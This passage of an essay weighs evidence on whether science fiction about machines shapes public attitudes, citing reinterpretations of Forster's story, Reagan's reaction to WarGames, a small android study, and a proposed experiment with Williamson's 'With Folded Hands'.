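There is little evidence for the foresight or influence that people often credit to these stories, and a story can be famous without having changed anyone's mind. March-Russel's *When the Machine Stops* describes how interpretations of Forster's story have changed. A 1966 television version reflected concerns about screens. In the 1990s readers found virtual reality and the World Wide Web in the story, and after the pandemic they read it as fiction about lockdown. This suggests that people bring their existing worries to a story, which makes it hard to tell how many of those worries came from it.

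Dingwall claims that Asimov's influence was almost the opposite of what Asimov intended, because engineers and entrepreneurs took his rules as a model. That may be true, but Dingwall doesn't measure it. A few effects of science fiction are easier to trace. Remote-controlled mechanical hands are called "waldoes" after a 1942 story by Robert Heinlein. And according to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), President Reagan watched *WarGames* in June 1983 and asked his top general whether someone could break into military computers. The general replied that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought, and 15 months later Reagan signed a directive on computer security. The film seems to have prompted Reagan's question, but its effect was on protecting computers from intruders, not on whether to rely on them.

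Experiments can separate a story's effect from its readers' earlier opinions. In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), Mara and Appel had 75 people meet a humanlike robot. Those who had first read a short story about it found it less eerie than those who had read an information leaflet or nothing. This small study measured first impressions, so it provides little evidence about whether someone would follow a robot's advice a week later.

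A better test would randomly assign some people to read "With Folded Hands", some to read a story about a helpful robot, and some to read something unrelated, then give them all a task with advice that is sometimes wrong. The results would show whether Williamson's story makes people better at telling good advice from bad or only more suspicious of all advice.
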